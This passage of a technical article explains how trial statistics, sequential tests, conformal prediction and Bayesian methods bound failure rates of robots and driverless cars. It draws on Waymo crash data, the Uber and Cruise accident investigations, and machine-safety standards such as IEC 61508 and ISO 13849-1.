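Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i missions out of n, and the left-hand side is the probability of k or fewer violations when the true rate is ε. By this formula, a trial that permits one violation needs about 4,740 missions to support a bound of 1 in 1,000, compared with 2,995 for a trial that permits none. The engineers must choose the length of the trial before it starts. The shorter trial carries a larger risk for the manufacturer. A robot that averages one violation in 10,000 missions has a 26% chance of failing it, compared with about 8% for the longer trial.

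The formulas require missions that represent the robot's future work. Manganaris and colleagues describe falsification, in which engineers search for failures. Because the engineers choose these missions instead of sampling them, they cannot put the number of searches that found no failure into the formulas. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that robot trials may depend on one another because they share equipment or an operator, or because they run continuously.

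Some clean runs may also test nothing. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) describes a simulated benchmark in which five of 200 tasks registered as successes after about 0.3 s, before the robot had meaningfully acted. If the evaluators had kept these tasks, a program that did nothing would have scored 2.5%. Similarly, a night mission through empty corridors would add to the delivery robot's n without providing evidence about collisions.

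### A simulated robot with 108 clean runs

Korchi and Waga (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Sequential Verification for Sensing-Efficient Robot Navigation under Perception Uncertainty*, simulated a disc-shaped robot crossing maps made of square cells, some blocked. Only the robot moves. Each scan gives a noisy reading for every visible cell, and the robot may enter new cells only after certifying them as free.

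A robot that scans until the readings look favourable will sometimes certify a blocked cell because of noise. Korchi and Waga limit this risk with a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the readings if the cell is free divided by their probability if it is blocked. For a blocked cell, the average value of this ratio stays at 1 however many scans the robot takes. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the ratio ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. If the robot certifies a cell only when its ratio reaches 1/α, it will certify a blocked cell with probability at most α, even if it checks the ratio after every scan and can stop at any time. Statisticians call such a method *anytime-valid*.

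The researchers divide a permitted collision probability, the failure bound ε (δ in their notation), among all the cells on the map. On a map of 512 × 512 cells with ε = 0.05, each cell's share is about 2 in 10 million. A free cell typically needs about three scans to pass the test at the lowest noise level and about eleven at the highest. The shares add up to a collision probability of at most 5% per journey, provided the robot knows its position exactly and the mathematical description of its sensor is correct.

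On 324 test journeys across 18 maps, the robot reached its goal every time without a collision. It took 45% fewer scans than a robot that always scanned four times at each position. About 43 or 44 points of this saving remained when both robots weighed risk equally in choosing their routes. Korchi and Waga also ran 108 journeys from an earlier stage of the study with four different error budgets:

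| Permitted collision probability, ε | Collisions | Journeys completed | Mean scans per journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 108 | 144.15 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 107 | 142.50 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 108 | 133.81 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 108 | 129.74 |

Completing 108 runs without a collision does not validate the assumptions behind the bound. Even if the runs were independent, they would show only that the collision rate is at most 2.7%, at 95% confidence. That is enough to confirm that the rate is within the budgets of 5% and 10%, but not those of 1% or 2%.

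The 108 journeys lie on only six maps, so the runs were not independent. If all the journeys on a map succeeded or failed together, there would be six independent results, and the bound would be 39%. Each of the table's four rows repeats the same journeys with the same sensor noise, so the rows do not add up to 432 independent runs.

In a separate test, Korchi and Waga made the sensor assumption false by giving the readings for each cell a persistent error, so that repeated scans no longer provided independent evidence. The robot completed none of its 54 journeys. It had no collisions, because it nearly always stopped for lack of certified cells. The robot that scanned four times at each position completed 30 journeys and collided in seven.

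### Stopping a trial early

Testers who check the results after every mission face the same problem as a robot that checks after every scan. The formula ε = 1 − β^(1/n) assumes that they fixed n in advance. Suppose they restart the count after each violation and stop once they have 2,995 clean missions in a row. A robot with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would be certain to pass eventually, after about 19,000 missions on average. If the manufacturer reported only the last 2,995, the record would look like a successful trial.

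In an anytime-valid trial, the testers update a running score after every mission. For the delivery robot, they could start the score at 1, multiply it by 0.9999/0.999 after each clean mission and divide it by 10 after each violation. These factors are likelihood ratios that compare a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with one of 1 in 1,000. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 or higher, the score does not grow on average, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

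The testers can therefore check the score at any time and claim the 1 in 1,000 bound with 95% confidence once it reaches 20. A robot with no violations reaches 20 after 3,327 missions, 11% more than the fixed trial requires. In return, a violation does not end the trial, but each one adds about 2,560 clean missions to the total needed. The testers still have to choose the multiplying factors before they start.

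Robotics researchers mostly use sequential tests to compare two control programs, which they call policies. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) found in simulation that repeating a conventional fixed-size test after each trial produced more false conclusions than its 5% limit allows. Their method, STEP, sets a maximum number of trials in advance and spreads the permitted error over them.

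The researchers tried STEP on a two-armed robot that folds towels. In 50 trials each, one version of the robot's policy succeeded 56% of the time and a version with longer training succeeded 92% of the time. STEP needed 19 to 23 trials of each version to distinguish them. But 100 trials each were too few to distinguish two policies that placed a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of trials. The researchers calculated that they would have to allow up to 500 trials per policy, about ten times the usual number, to reach a confident verdict.

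Graded scores can shorten such comparisons. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) introduced N-SCORE, an anytime-valid test that gives partial credit for unfinished tasks. On data that included more than 4,500 hardware runs, it needed up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests. The saving applies to detecting differences in average performance, whereas a failure bound concerns rare events. For example, a delivery robot that usually stops with half a metre to spare may still touch someone once in 500 missions.

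### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* uses past prediction errors to calculate an error range with a stated coverage rate. Suppose the delivery robot has a program that predicts where a person will be over the next second. The engineers could calibrate it as follows:

1. They finish training the program, then record 19 new encounters with people.
2. For each encounter, they note the largest distance between the person's predicted and actual positions.
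3. They take the largest of the 19 distances, say 0.40 m.
4. In later encounters, the robot treats everything within 0.40 m of a predicted position as occupied.

If the next encounter is of the same kind as the 19 recorded ones, its error is as likely as any of theirs to be the largest of the 20, so it is the largest with probability 1/20. The person therefore stays within 0.40 m of the predictions with probability 95%.

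This argument requires *exchangeability*, which means that the order of the encounters does not affect their joint probability. It does not require normally distributed errors or a good prediction program. A poor program produces larger circles, which leave the robot less room to drive.

The 95% is an average over all the sets of 19 encounters the engineers might have recorded. A set with mostly predictable people may give a circle that is too small. If the errors vary continuously, true coverage is below some value c only when all 19 recorded errors fall within the smallest fraction c of possible errors, which has probability c¹⁹. Setting c¹⁹ = 0.05 gives c ≈ 0.854, so one calibration set in twenty gives true coverage below about 85%. This is the zero-failure formula again, with a failure rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/19) ≈ 14.6%.

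With more data, a bad calibration set reduces coverage less. With 199 encounters, the engineers can use the tenth-largest error and still get 95% coverage on average, and now one set in twenty gives coverage below about 92%.

Even reliable 95% coverage is low for a robot that meets 20 people on a mission. If the encounters are independent, at least one person leaves the predicted circle on 64% of missions, though not every such error would lead to contact. For 99.9% coverage per encounter, the engineers need at least 999 recorded encounters if coverage only has to hold on average across possible calibration sets, and at least 2,995 if they want 95% confidence that it holds for the set they collected.

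Conformal prediction can also determine when a robot should ask for help. In KnowNo, which Allen Ren and colleagues at Princeton University and Google DeepMind published in 2023, a language model scores several possible next actions. The robot keeps every action that scores above a threshold set using calibration tasks. If only one action remains, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks a person to choose. For tasks like those used in calibration, the kept actions include the correct one at a chosen rate, averaged over calibration sets. The robot's success also depends on people answering correctly.

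### When people or places change

Suppose the engineers recorded their encounters with afternoon visitors, and the 0.40 m circle contains the prediction error in 95% of encounters with visitors but only 60% of those with running staff. If running staff later make up a tenth of encounters, coverage falls to 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 91.5%, and the share of errors outside the circle rises from 5% to 8.5%. The engineers could not have discovered this by recording another thousand afternoon visitors.

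The robot can cause such a change itself. Once it uses the circles to plan its route, it may drive closer to people than it did during calibration, and they may step aside or stop more suddenly.

In a hardware experiment, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues trained a robot to clean up a spill and ran the same policy in two slightly different settings, with 50 trials in each. The robot succeeded in 80% of trials with a white towel and a short blue mug, which resembled its training data, and in 28% with a checked towel and a tall cyan mug. A bound based on the first setting would have been useless for the second. For the delivery robot, engineers can run separate trials for visiting time, night shifts and emergencies, but each condition needs its own 2,995 missions without a failure to support a bound of 1 in 1,000.

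### A safety filter with a fixed opponent

The person in a trial can also limit what the bound covers. In *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, Hu (2026) tested a *safety filter*, a program that replaces a robot's planned action when that action might lead to danger. In the simulation, a car approaches a person crossing the road and must infer whether they are a pedestrian or a Segway rider, and where they are going. As the car observes the person, the filter rules out unlikely movements, so it intervenes less often than a filter that guards against those movements too. Hu trained a second program to control the person and cause accidents, and it learned to move the person in ways that hid their intentions.

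In 20,000 simulated runs of up to 10 s, the car hit the person or left the road 438 times, a rate of 2.19%. The binomial formula gives an upper bound of 2.66% on the failure rate, at 99.999% confidence. The car misjudged the person's possible movements in 475 runs, and 71% of those ended in failure, compared with about 0.5% of the others.

Hu therefore trained a classifier to predict, from the starting situation, whether the car's judgement would be reliable. Another 20,000 runs, all started from situations the classifier accepted, produced 107 failures, giving a bound of 0.79%. In a separate test, the classifier rejected about 4.7% of starting situations, which the car would have to hand over to a human driver or a more cautious filter. The reduced bound applies only to situations the classifier accepts, so a buyer would also need to know how often accidents happen after a handover.

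Both bounds hold only for the fixed policy that controlled the simulated person. Hu expects, based on experience, that less aggressive people will cause no more failures than this opponent, but the theorem does not prove this. A child who starts to cross and then runs back is not trying to cause an accident, but might still confuse the car in a way the trained opponent never tried.

A worst-case proof would also cover the child, provided the child moved no faster than the proof assumes. Hu's method gives up that generality so that its filter interferes less. Its result is a failure rate measured against one difficult opponent in a simulation, which may differ from a real road.

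### Trials of learned robots on hardware

Laboratory trials avoid the gap between simulation and hardware, but they are slow. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, measuring a success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 real runs in the worst case. With 20 runs per policy, one policy can score 18 percentage points higher than another and still have more than a one-in-ten chance of being worse.

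*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) is one of the more careful hardware studies. The team, at the Toyota Research Institute, ran 1,800 real trials, 50 for each combination of task, policy and test condition. The operators did not know which policy they were testing. For each starting arrangement of objects, they ran every policy in random order, using a picture overlaid on the camera image to put the objects back in the same places.

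Policies trained first on many tasks and then on the task being tested did better overall than policies trained on one task alone. Success rates fell on most tasks when the researchers changed the test conditions, but the effects were not always predictable. In one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, the robot never left its starting position in 89 of 200 runs under the original conditions, but this failure disappeared under the changed conditions.

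The study also shows that a simulation can underestimate a robot. In one task, turning a mug the right way up, the robot succeeded more often on hardware than in simulation. The simulator stopped each run at a time limit, whereas human operators let the robot keep trying. When the team cut the real runs off at the same limit, the success rate was similarly low. The robot also did better on hardware in a second task, and the team could not explain why.

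Scoring errors matter more as failures become rarer. A second group of reviewers checked about 27% of the team's nearly 2,700 recorded runs and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.31% of them. Disagreement at that rate hardly affects a comparison between success rates near 50%, but it is more than twenty times the delivery robot's permitted failure rate. If observers notice only half of all contacts, 2,995 missions with no recorded contact support a bound of only 1 in 500. The hospital would do better to detect contacts with a pressure-sensitive bumper and check how often the bumper misses them.

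The TRI team's uncertainty estimates also apply only to the policies it tested, because they leave out random variation in training. If a manufacturer retrains the delivery robot's software after the trial, the 2,995 missions are evidence about the new version only if someone can show that the update leaves the relevant behaviour unchanged.

Engineers can reduce the number of real trials by combining them with simulation. The method in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) runs a policy in many simulated environments and repeats a random subset on hardware. It then corrects the simulated average by the average difference between the paired results. If the delivery robot fails on 1% of 10,000 simulated missions, and its failure rate on 100 paired missions is two percentage points higher on hardware than in simulation, the corrected estimate is 3%.

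Adding simulated missions to a set of paired missions, each run both in simulation and on hardware, helps engineers estimate an ordinary success rate if the simulator usually predicts the real outcome. It helps much less with rare failures. Suppose none of 100 paired missions ends in contact, either in simulation or on hardware. Real corridors might still produce a kind of contact that the simulator never reproduces. However many simulated missions the engineers add, the 100 real ones can show only that the rate of such contact is below about 3%, at 95% confidence.

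### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

Bayesian methods can give a lower estimate of the failure rate from the same failure-free record by using what engineers already believe. They start with a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and update it with the trial results. Engineers can then state the probability that the failure rate is below some value, which a confidence level does not provide. But when the robot has never failed, that probability depends heavily on the prior.

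Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, reduced this dependence by asking engineers for only part of a prior. An engineer might be 90% sure that the delivery robot fails on at most 1 in 10,000 missions, but unable to say how likely each rate is within that range. Many priors fit this statement, and Zhao and colleagues derived formulas for the lowest and highest expected failure rates they could give after a period without failures.

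Suppose the robot then completes 1,000 missions without a failure. By the formula for the highest value, its expected failure rate is at most about 1.4 in 10,000. If the engineer had been only 50% sure at the start, the figure would be about 3.8 in 10,000, a difference due entirely to the engineer's initial belief. The zero-failure formula, which uses no prior, gives a bound of 30 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. This would not exactly match the other figures anyway, because a 95% bound and an expected rate are different quantities.

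Zhao and colleagues demonstrated their method on a simulated underwater robot that inspects and cleans the mooring chains of floating wind turbines. The probability of mission failure had to stay at or below 5%. Before each attempt to clean a chain, the robot updated its estimates and checked which plans still met this limit and its energy budget. At the third chain, all eight plans met both at first. Seven did after one failed attempt, and five did after a second. The third attempt succeeded.

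The prior for catastrophic damage gave about an 88% probability that the damage rate was below a figure between 1 and 2 in 100 million per unit of operating time. No trial of practical length could check a rate that small. Zhao and colleagues say that the true rate lies within their calculated interval, but their theorem only bounds the expected rate across all priors that fit the engineers' statements. If those statements are too optimistic, the true rate can lie above the interval. A hospital given such an estimate should ask what the engineers believed before the trial and have them repeat the calculation with a less favourable prior.

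## Service records, accidents and required failure rates

A failure bound that looks small for one robot can mean daily accidents across a fleet. Suppose a manufacturer has 500 delivery robots in hospitals, each making 20 missions a day, and the probability that a moving robot touches someone is ε = 10⁻⁴ per mission, a tenth of the illustrative 1 in 1,000. The fleet makes 10,000 missions a day, so the manufacturer should expect about one contact a day. A hospital with a single robot would see a contact roughly every 500 days and might regard each one as an isolated accident.

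Whether failures are independent affects their timing but not their expected number. Independent failures would produce at least one contact on about 63% of days. Robots that run the same software share its faults, so their failures can happen close together. In December 2023, two driverless cars operated by the taxi company Waymo hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and the software in both cars wrongly predicted the pickup's path.

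The manufacturer would need a failure probability of about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per mission to reduce the hospital fleet's expected contacts to one a year. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 11 million missions without a failure, by the zero-failure formula. All 500 robots would need three years to complete that many missions, so the manufacturer could not have the evidence before selling them.

### Why testing cannot show very low rates

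Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a computer whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most 10⁻⁹, which corresponds to an average of about 10¹⁰ hours between failures. Engineers testing one such computer would wait 1.1 million years, on average, for the first failure. If they tested 10,000 copies at once, they would still wait 114 years on average, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

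Testing would still take too long if programmers repaired faults as they appeared. Butler and Finelli took data from six experimental programs, fitted a curve to each program's failure rate as programmers removed its bugs, and extended the curves to the required level. At ten inputs a second, which is also the rate of the delivery robot's controller, the requirement allows about 3 failures in 10¹⁵ inputs. One program would reach this level after programmers removed 23 bugs, but the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear.

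Testing takes less time for software that acts rarely and can be tested quickly. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the same calculation gives 1.3 years of testing. A program that only decides whether to trigger an emergency stop might meet these conditions, provided that the simulated inputs resemble real ones, but the complete robot does not, because its wheels and brakes cannot run faster than real time.

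Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask what a clean record should mean to somebody with no prior opinion about a system. Under one mathematical description of such ignorance, after t₀ hours without a failure the probability of another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a delivery robot with 1,000 failure-free hours has an even chance of completing another 1,000 without failure, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing a million. Engineers who conclude from only 1,000 hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours must, in effect, have believed this before they started.

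Debugging improves reliability more slowly as it continues. In test data from a command-and-control system, the estimated mean time to failure was 289 units of running time after 6,380 units of testing, so testing had taken 22 times as long as the estimate. By the time the estimate reached 1,054 units, testing had taken 70 times as long. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain cause failures only rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

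One proposed workaround is to have different teams write two or more programs for the same job, so that one can mask another's mistakes. If two programs failed independently, each on 1 input in 100,000, they would fail together on 1 in 10 billion. Butler and Finelli reject the assumption of independence because no practical experiment could confirm it at such low rates. Littlewood and Strigini add that some inputs are harder than others. For example, two vision programs from different companies may both miss a nurse in a white uniform against a white wall.

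A very low target can still be reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini cite the aviation requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour and note that, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. A fleet that large needs the low rate, even though nobody can demonstrate it by testing.

For cars the targets are less extreme, because human drivers crash fairly often. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they match the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The times in the table assume 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

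| What the test should show, at 95% confidence | Miles | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The death rate is at most the human rate, if nobody dies during the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The death rate is below the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 5 billion | 225 years |
| The death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |

The 5 billion miles would give only an even chance of detecting the difference. Injury rates are much easier to test. Human drivers have about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match that rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before releasing their cars.

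### The largest driverless record

Waymo has since driven almost as far as the first row of the table requires, though it covered most of the distance after opening its service to the public. By the end of June 2026 its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
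|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The rates include crashes that other drivers caused. Waymo's crash data come from reports that US law requires it to file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The human figures come from police records in the same counties, excluding freeways, and Waymo weights them towards the districts where its cars drive most.

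Waymo compares its cars with human drivers by counting crashed vehicles per mile for both, because a crash between two human drivers involves two human-driven vehicles, while a crash between a Waymo car and a human driver adds only one vehicle to Waymo's total. In 2022, human drivers in the US had about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a driverless fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the human crash rate could therefore make the fleet look almost twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is.

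For the any-injury comparison, Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to the police, and raises the benchmark accordingly. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower, instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries. However, it uses the police report to classify a crash as serious, and marks the crash as "unknown" if it cannot obtain the report in time, so its serious-injury rate of 0.01 may rise later.

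*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), independently found a similar result in an older and smaller sample. It examined federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Teoh and colleagues removed duplicates, incidents on private property and events such as running over debris, which left 736 crashes of highly automated vehicles from several companies. They read each narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. About 22% met this test, counting doubtful cases as reportable.

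*Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that 64 of the qualifying crashes involved a Waymo car with no human driver. *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (TechSpot, 2026) gives a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often.

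The method's weak point is its judgement of which crashes people would report. Teoh and colleagues applied this judgement only to the automated cars, since the human crashes were already in police files, so strict readers would have lowered Waymo's rate without changing the human rate. But they would have had to be very strict to account for the whole difference, because the two rates would be equal only if about 203 Waymo crashes had been judged reportable instead of 64. The method also takes too much work to repeat as fleets grow, as the researchers acknowledge.

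The results for individual cities are less settled. Waymo's figures show its largest reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, at 90%, compared with 71% in Phoenix and 65% in Los Angeles. The IIHS study found the smallest reduction in crashes of the three in San Francisco, at 35%, compared with 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles. Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the low figure. The benchmarks also differ, because Waymo adjusts its benchmark towards the busy districts its cars serve, while the IIHS researchers used whole urban areas, where many people drive on quieter streets. In Austin, Waymo's cars had a slightly higher crash rate than human drivers in the IIHS study, though the sample was small, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

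Streetsblog USA objects in a headline that human driving is too low a standard. The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo would also like to compare its crash rate with that of sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles such people drive.

### Injuries and deaths

The record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would over the same distance. Waymo's percentages imply about 183 crashes with an injury, compared with about 1,024 for human drivers, and 3 with a serious injury or a death, compared with about 58. Chance alone could not plausibly produce either gap. Even at the top of the 95% range for three events, Waymo's true rate would correspond to about 9 serious crashes over that distance.

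Deaths are too rare for such a comparison. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have been involved in about 3 deaths over 271.3 million miles. *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) lists three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars, none of which appeared to be the Waymo's fault. In San Francisco, a human driver set off a collision of at least five vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Infobae, 2026) dates that crash to January 2025. A motorcyclist died in Arizona later that year after hitting another Waymo. The third crash killed a pedestrian in Dallas in August 2026, after the period the mileage figure covers.

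Two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate between 0.1 and 2.7 per 100 million miles. The human rate lies well inside that range, although the comparison is rough because the human figure counts deaths rather than fatal crashes and includes freeway driving. Waymo does not publish a separate result for deaths and says it has not driven far enough to detect a difference.

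Leaving out both crashes because other people seem to have caused them would still leave the comparison inconclusive. The 95% bound would fall to about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate, but the human rate would also fall because it would have to leave out deaths that the other party caused. Even a fleet with a death rate 80% below the human one would have only a 55% chance of completing Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles without a death.

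The record also averages over every version of the software that Waymo has used. If an update introduced a fault last month, several years of good driving would hide it. Injury rates also don't reveal dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because the cars could drive past school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo bases the decision to release new software on a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is reasonable, and uses its crash statistics only as a later check on that argument.

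### Crash counts and missing mileage

In Los Angeles County, Waymo reported 69 crashes in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in 2026 up to early October, according to the Los Angeles Times. Of the 186 crashes in 2026, 82 happened while the Waymo car was standing still, and more than 80% caused no apparent injury. The rising count reflects a growing fleet. Waymo drove about 5 million driverless miles in the city in 2024, or about 14 crashes per million miles. It drove about 62 million from January 2025 to June 2026, and the rate for that period is below 7 even if all the crashes up to October are counted.

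Some of this fall may come from a change in the rules. Companies previously had to report any physical contact, but in June 2025 NHTSA raised the threshold to something closer to what police record for human drivers, so companies could leave out minor scrapes. A hospital that changes its definition of an "incident" halfway through a robot's first year will have the same trouble comparing its figures from before and after the change.

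Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the United States has no national requirement to report mileage and other companies publish few figures or none. The public can count those companies' crashes but cannot work out how often they happen per mile. According to Claims Journal, the IIHS report found that the present system is not good enough "to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

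Even fewer records exist for robots used outside public roads. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths in US death records, most of them involving robots fixed in one place. Employers must also tell the government when a worker dies, has an amputation, loses an eye or is admitted to hospital. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents in these reports from 2015 to 2022. Mobile robots were involved in 23 of them and mainly broke people's legs and feet. Neither count includes the hours the robots worked, so neither gives a failure rate.

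These employer reports also cover workers, not patients or visitors. If the delivery robot knocks over a patient's husband, the hospital may write an internal report that no other hospital sees. The severe-injury figures omit minor injuries to workers, such as a porter's bruised shin. NHTSA's order applies to motor vehicles on public roads, so it covers neither a robot in a corridor nor a small delivery robot on the pavement. There appears to be no public register of working hours or injuries for humanoid robots. Two-legged robots also cannot rely on cutting the power, the simplest fallback for wheeled machines, because they may fall on somebody.

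A hospital group could fill part of the gap by recording every contact, including harmless ones, along with the number of missions, encounters and travelling hours, and by pooling the records of all its robots. With 500 robots, it would record 3.65 million missions a year, more than a thousand times the number in the trial that supports a bound of 1 in 1,000.

### Accidents in which an assumption failed

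Accident reports cover few failures, but they give details of each one that crash rates leave out. In two investigated accidents, the car had room or time to avoid the worst harm, but its software acted on an incorrect assessment of the situation.

On 18 March 2018 a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 s before impact. The car was travelling at about 20 m/s, so it was then roughly 110 m away. With a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 8 m/s², it could have stopped in about 35 m.

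The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It labelled her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily into the car's path. The software registered an imminent collision 1.2 s before impact, but a built-in delay held back its response for one second. Uber had added the delay to prevent needless emergency braking. The company relied on the person behind the wheel to brake in such cases, but that person was looking at her phone.

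A theorem about stopping distance could have been correct for this car and still have protected nobody, because it would have assumed that the software correctly locates people and predicts where they are heading, and that the brakes act within a known time. The equivalent fault in the delivery robot would be a program that recognises people only when they are upright. It would not recognise a patient who had fallen in the corridor, so even good brakes would not protect them.

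The second accident happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 6 m. An engineering analysis that Cruise commissioned found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The planned response to a minor side impact was to move out of the traffic, but the car should have stayed still because the pedestrian was under it.

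In this case, the fallback failed. The delivery robot's fallback is an emergency stop, and a manufacturer might sensibly add a second step in which the robot moves to the wall so that beds can pass. Before that step, somebody has to establish that no drip line, sleeve or person is caught on the cabinet. Passive safety would not be enough, because it does not cover what the robot does after the first contact.

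Cruise recalled 950 cars and estimated that, without new software, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at the higher rate, testers would need to drive about 30 million miles without such a collision to show with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher. Over the distance Waymo has driven, such a fault would cause about 3 to 27 collisions. The fault is too rare to find by test driving, but a large fleet would drive far enough for it to hurt people. Service records also depend on complete reporting. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

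Teoh and colleagues report that the Safety Board is investigating a more recent crash, in 2026, in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child in a school zone and caused minor injuries. Waymo said that the child ran out from behind a parked vehicle and that the car braked from about 17 to under 6 miles per hour before contact. If so, the car faced the same limit as the robot passing the linen trolley. Its brakes and software may have worked as designed, and the remaining dispute is over how fast a car should pass hidden spaces outside a school.

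### What the standards require

The very low failure rates in machine safety standards are for dangerous failures of safety functions, which is a narrower measure than the rate of accidents. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO 13849-1, its counterpart for machinery, both use these terms. A *safety function* is a task that a control system performs to reduce a risk, such as stopping the robot when the scanner detects a person within 1.38 m. A *dangerous failure* is one that could prevent the function from working when somebody needs it.

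IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), and ISO 13849-1 grades them by performance level (PL). For functions that operate often or continuously, the levels correspond to these rates:

| Dangerous failures per hour | IEC 61508 | ISO 13849-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none | PL a |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | PL b and PL c |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | PL d |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | PL e |
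| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | none |

Manufacturers calculate these figures from the failure rates of parts and the way the parts are connected, rather than by running complete robots for a million hours. A single-channel stop circuit with a mean time to dangerous failure of 100 years has a rate of 1/(100 × 8,760), or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is PL c. A second channel and automatic self-tests can lower the rate by a factor of ten or more, if one cause seldom disables both channels.

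The calculation covers random hardware failures, such as a relay that sticks. Programming mistakes are present from the first day and have no wear-out rate, so both standards deal with them mainly through rules for design, review and testing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing of software at SIL 4, while conceding that it is very difficult to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way. The hospital can therefore conclude from a SIL 3 certificate that the calculated hardware failure rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour and that the developers followed the prescribed process, but not that anybody measured the software's failure rate at that level.

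The difference is large in the fleet of 500. If each mission lasts five minutes, the robots travel for about 304,000 hours a year. At the PL d limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the manufacturer should expect about 0.3 dangerous failures of the stop function a year, many of which would harm nobody because no one was in the way. A failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per mission would still allow the same robots to touch somebody every day, even if every stop circuit worked. The scanner might be mounted too high to detect a child, or the distance that triggers the stop might be too short.

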